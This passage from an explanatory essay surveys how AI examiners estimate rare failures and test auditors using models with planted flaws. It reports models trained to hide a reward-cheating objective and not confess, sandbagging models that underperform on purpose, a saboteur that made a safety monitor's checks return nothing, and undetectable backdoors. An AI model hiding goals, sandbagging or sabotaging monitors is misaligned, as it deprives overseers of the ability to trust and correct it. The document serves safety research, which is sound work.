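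The total risk can be high even if no single question is dangerous. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Like the $3/n$ bound, these forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. They also need a score for each response. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that the model gave to a harmful text or keyword chosen in advance. An examiner who can't recognise an error in a proof can't produce such a score. The method also needs near misses, which some failures may not have. If a model misbehaves only when a question contains a certain password, its worst responses to other questions may give no warning.

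Related extrapolations have proved fragile. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) compared the toxicity of four models' worst replies. The estimated shape of the extremes added no information beyond the average score and a simpler measure of the worst scores. The paper also identifies three statistical mistakes that would each have produced a publishable false positive.

### Probabilities too small to sample

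Before Jones and colleagues made their forecasts, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on low-probability estimation in much smaller models, with one, two or four layers (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). The problem is to estimate how often a model produces an unwanted output that is too rare to sample, given an exact description of the inputs and the output. In their tests, the output was a particular next token with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established that probability by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each method 65,536 runs to estimate it.

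One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the output likely and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, each failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. The other family, activation extrapolation, works from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One version splits each recorded state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the output's estimated probability is the share of them that would produce it.

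Importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up, reports problems with both families. Importance sampling often does return zero for the rarest outputs, and the recombining method tends to overestimate because it wrongly treats the two parts as independent. The paper's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the one before. When overestimates and underestimates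 count equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. An examiner who mainly fears underestimates might still prefer recombination because it tends to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu also note that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. Nobody would have those probabilities for a deployed model, so the earlier results depended partly on an answer key.

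*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling in a setting closer to ordinary use, estimating how often a given query leads to a harmful response. It alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful responses more often, then corrects the estimate for that change. Studying rare harmful responses this way takes much less sampling, but someone still has to define what counts as harmful.

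### Testing the examiner with planted flaws

Another approach is to test the examiner instead of the model. In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, give the model to an examiner who doesn't know what the flaw is, and count how often the examiner finds it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential auditing experiment in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective of cheating for reward and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

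People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI auditors that can replay it many times. Given the same model, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the suspicious transcripts it produced.

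AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and praising Anthropic researchers whatever they write. They planted each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It got ten guesses per run, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

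The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many openings for the subject model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. How the flaw was planted mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the flaw from conversations and had the stronger training.

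More evidence didn't always help. Agents that could read summaries of an earlier automated audit questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and did slightly worse overall. In one case, the summaries described the planted behaviour, in which the model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

The AuditBench agent searches on the premise that there is something to find, so it never has to declare a model clean. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could make that judgment, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, made the monitor's checks return nothing. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher with two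 hours to reach a verdict identified all five models correctly.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, so anyone who read nothing else would have reported a null result for the other two. The transcripts for those two contained plain evidence of sabotage, including statements of intent, but it got lost among thousands of examples of milder misbehaviour. These models also did not try to hide, so the test provides little evidence about models that do.

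Auditors did much worse when another team was trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In up to 160 person-hours, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They flagged four models, including all three harmless ones, and cleared a sandbagger. In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

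### From a detection rate to a probability

An examiner's record on planted flaws can show how much its null result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain kind of flaw, and the examiner finds 70% of such flaws. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would have the flaw, and the examiner would find it in 14 and miss it in six. If the examiner never raises a false alarm, it would find nothing in the 80 sound models. Six of the 86 models with a null result would then have the flaw, so a null result should lower the developer's estimate from 20% to about 7%.

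In general, with a prior probability $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the chance that a model has the flaw after a null result is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

False alarms matter less here than after a positive result. If the examiner wrongly flags 10% of sound models, the probability that this model is unsound rises only to 7.7%. The prior matters more, since a developer who started at 50% would still be at 23% after the search found nothing.

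The 70% success rate is also uncertain. It matches the seven of ten behaviours that Anthropic's agent found, but with only ten behaviours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The chance that the model has a flaw even though the audit found nothing would then range from about 14% down to 2%. If the success rate were 22.2%, as on the hardest AuditBench models, that chance would be 16%, and the audit would provide little reassurance.

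A second audit would bring the 7% down to about 2% if its misses were independent of the first one's, but often they won't be. Using ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but rarely noticed the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. If an examiner always finds seven kinds of flaw and never finds the other three, its average is 70%, but repeating the same audit adds nothing. A different tool might help. An agent that had the model write the user's side of a conversation found the special treatment of Anthropic researchers in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

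### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The calculation assumes that the examiner would find a natural flaw as often as a planted one, but natural flaws may be harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes its internal activity in ways that researchers can read. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged more diffusely during training. Direct questions also revealed the planted behaviour in many of their models, until the researchers trained the models not to disclose it.

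Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberately training a model to underperform may produce a flaw that is harder to detect than one that arises by accident. A model that decided for itself to underperform might discuss the plan in its written reasoning, but the model they trained had no need to.

Detection rates vary even among planted flaws of one type. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and had an agent look for them. The agent found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Models that mentioned their bias more often were much easier to catch through questions alone, with a correlation of 0.79. A detection rate therefore partly measures how often the planted models mention their flaws, and nobody knows how often a model with a natural flaw will mention it.

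Auditing agents have found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic reports that its agent found odd behaviours in Claude 4 before release, including a tendency to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But like CriticGPT's discoveries in supposedly flawless training data, these findings don't give a detection rate.

A cautious developer could plant many kinds of flaw in several ways and use the lowest detection rate, not the average. This would guard against the differences found so far, but not against a flaw that no person would think of planting, which is a particular concern with a superhuman model.

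### Failures that no search could find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses cryptography to show that, in theory, a model can have failures that no efficient search over questions can find.

This result shows only that such failures can exist, and people disagree about how much it should worry a developer who trains a model in the ordinary way. One view is that it hardly applies, because somebody has to design such a failure and nothing about ordinary training would hide failures so thoroughly. The failures that researchers have measured seem much easier to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, they cluster on a few inputs, so finding one helps locate others. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, questions that had not yet produced a failure often helped predict worse ones.

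The other view is that the developer's own efforts could move a model towards the worst case. Developers who train away every failure they find will be left with the ones their searches miss. Wu and Hilton note that models trained to resist one search method often remain vulnerable to others. Even without a malicious designer, a capable model with goals of its own could also wait for something that testers can't imitate before misbehaving. Srivastava concludes that assurance against the worst case requires something besides questions, such as guarantees from training, tools for reading a model's internal activity, or monitoring after release.

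The first view fits the evidence on current models better, but that evidence is biased in its favour. Researchers can study only the failures they planted or found, so their results would look much the same even if there were others they could not find. For now, the theorem is a good reason not to treat a null result as proof that a model is safe, but only a weak reason to think that any particular model has hidden failures.
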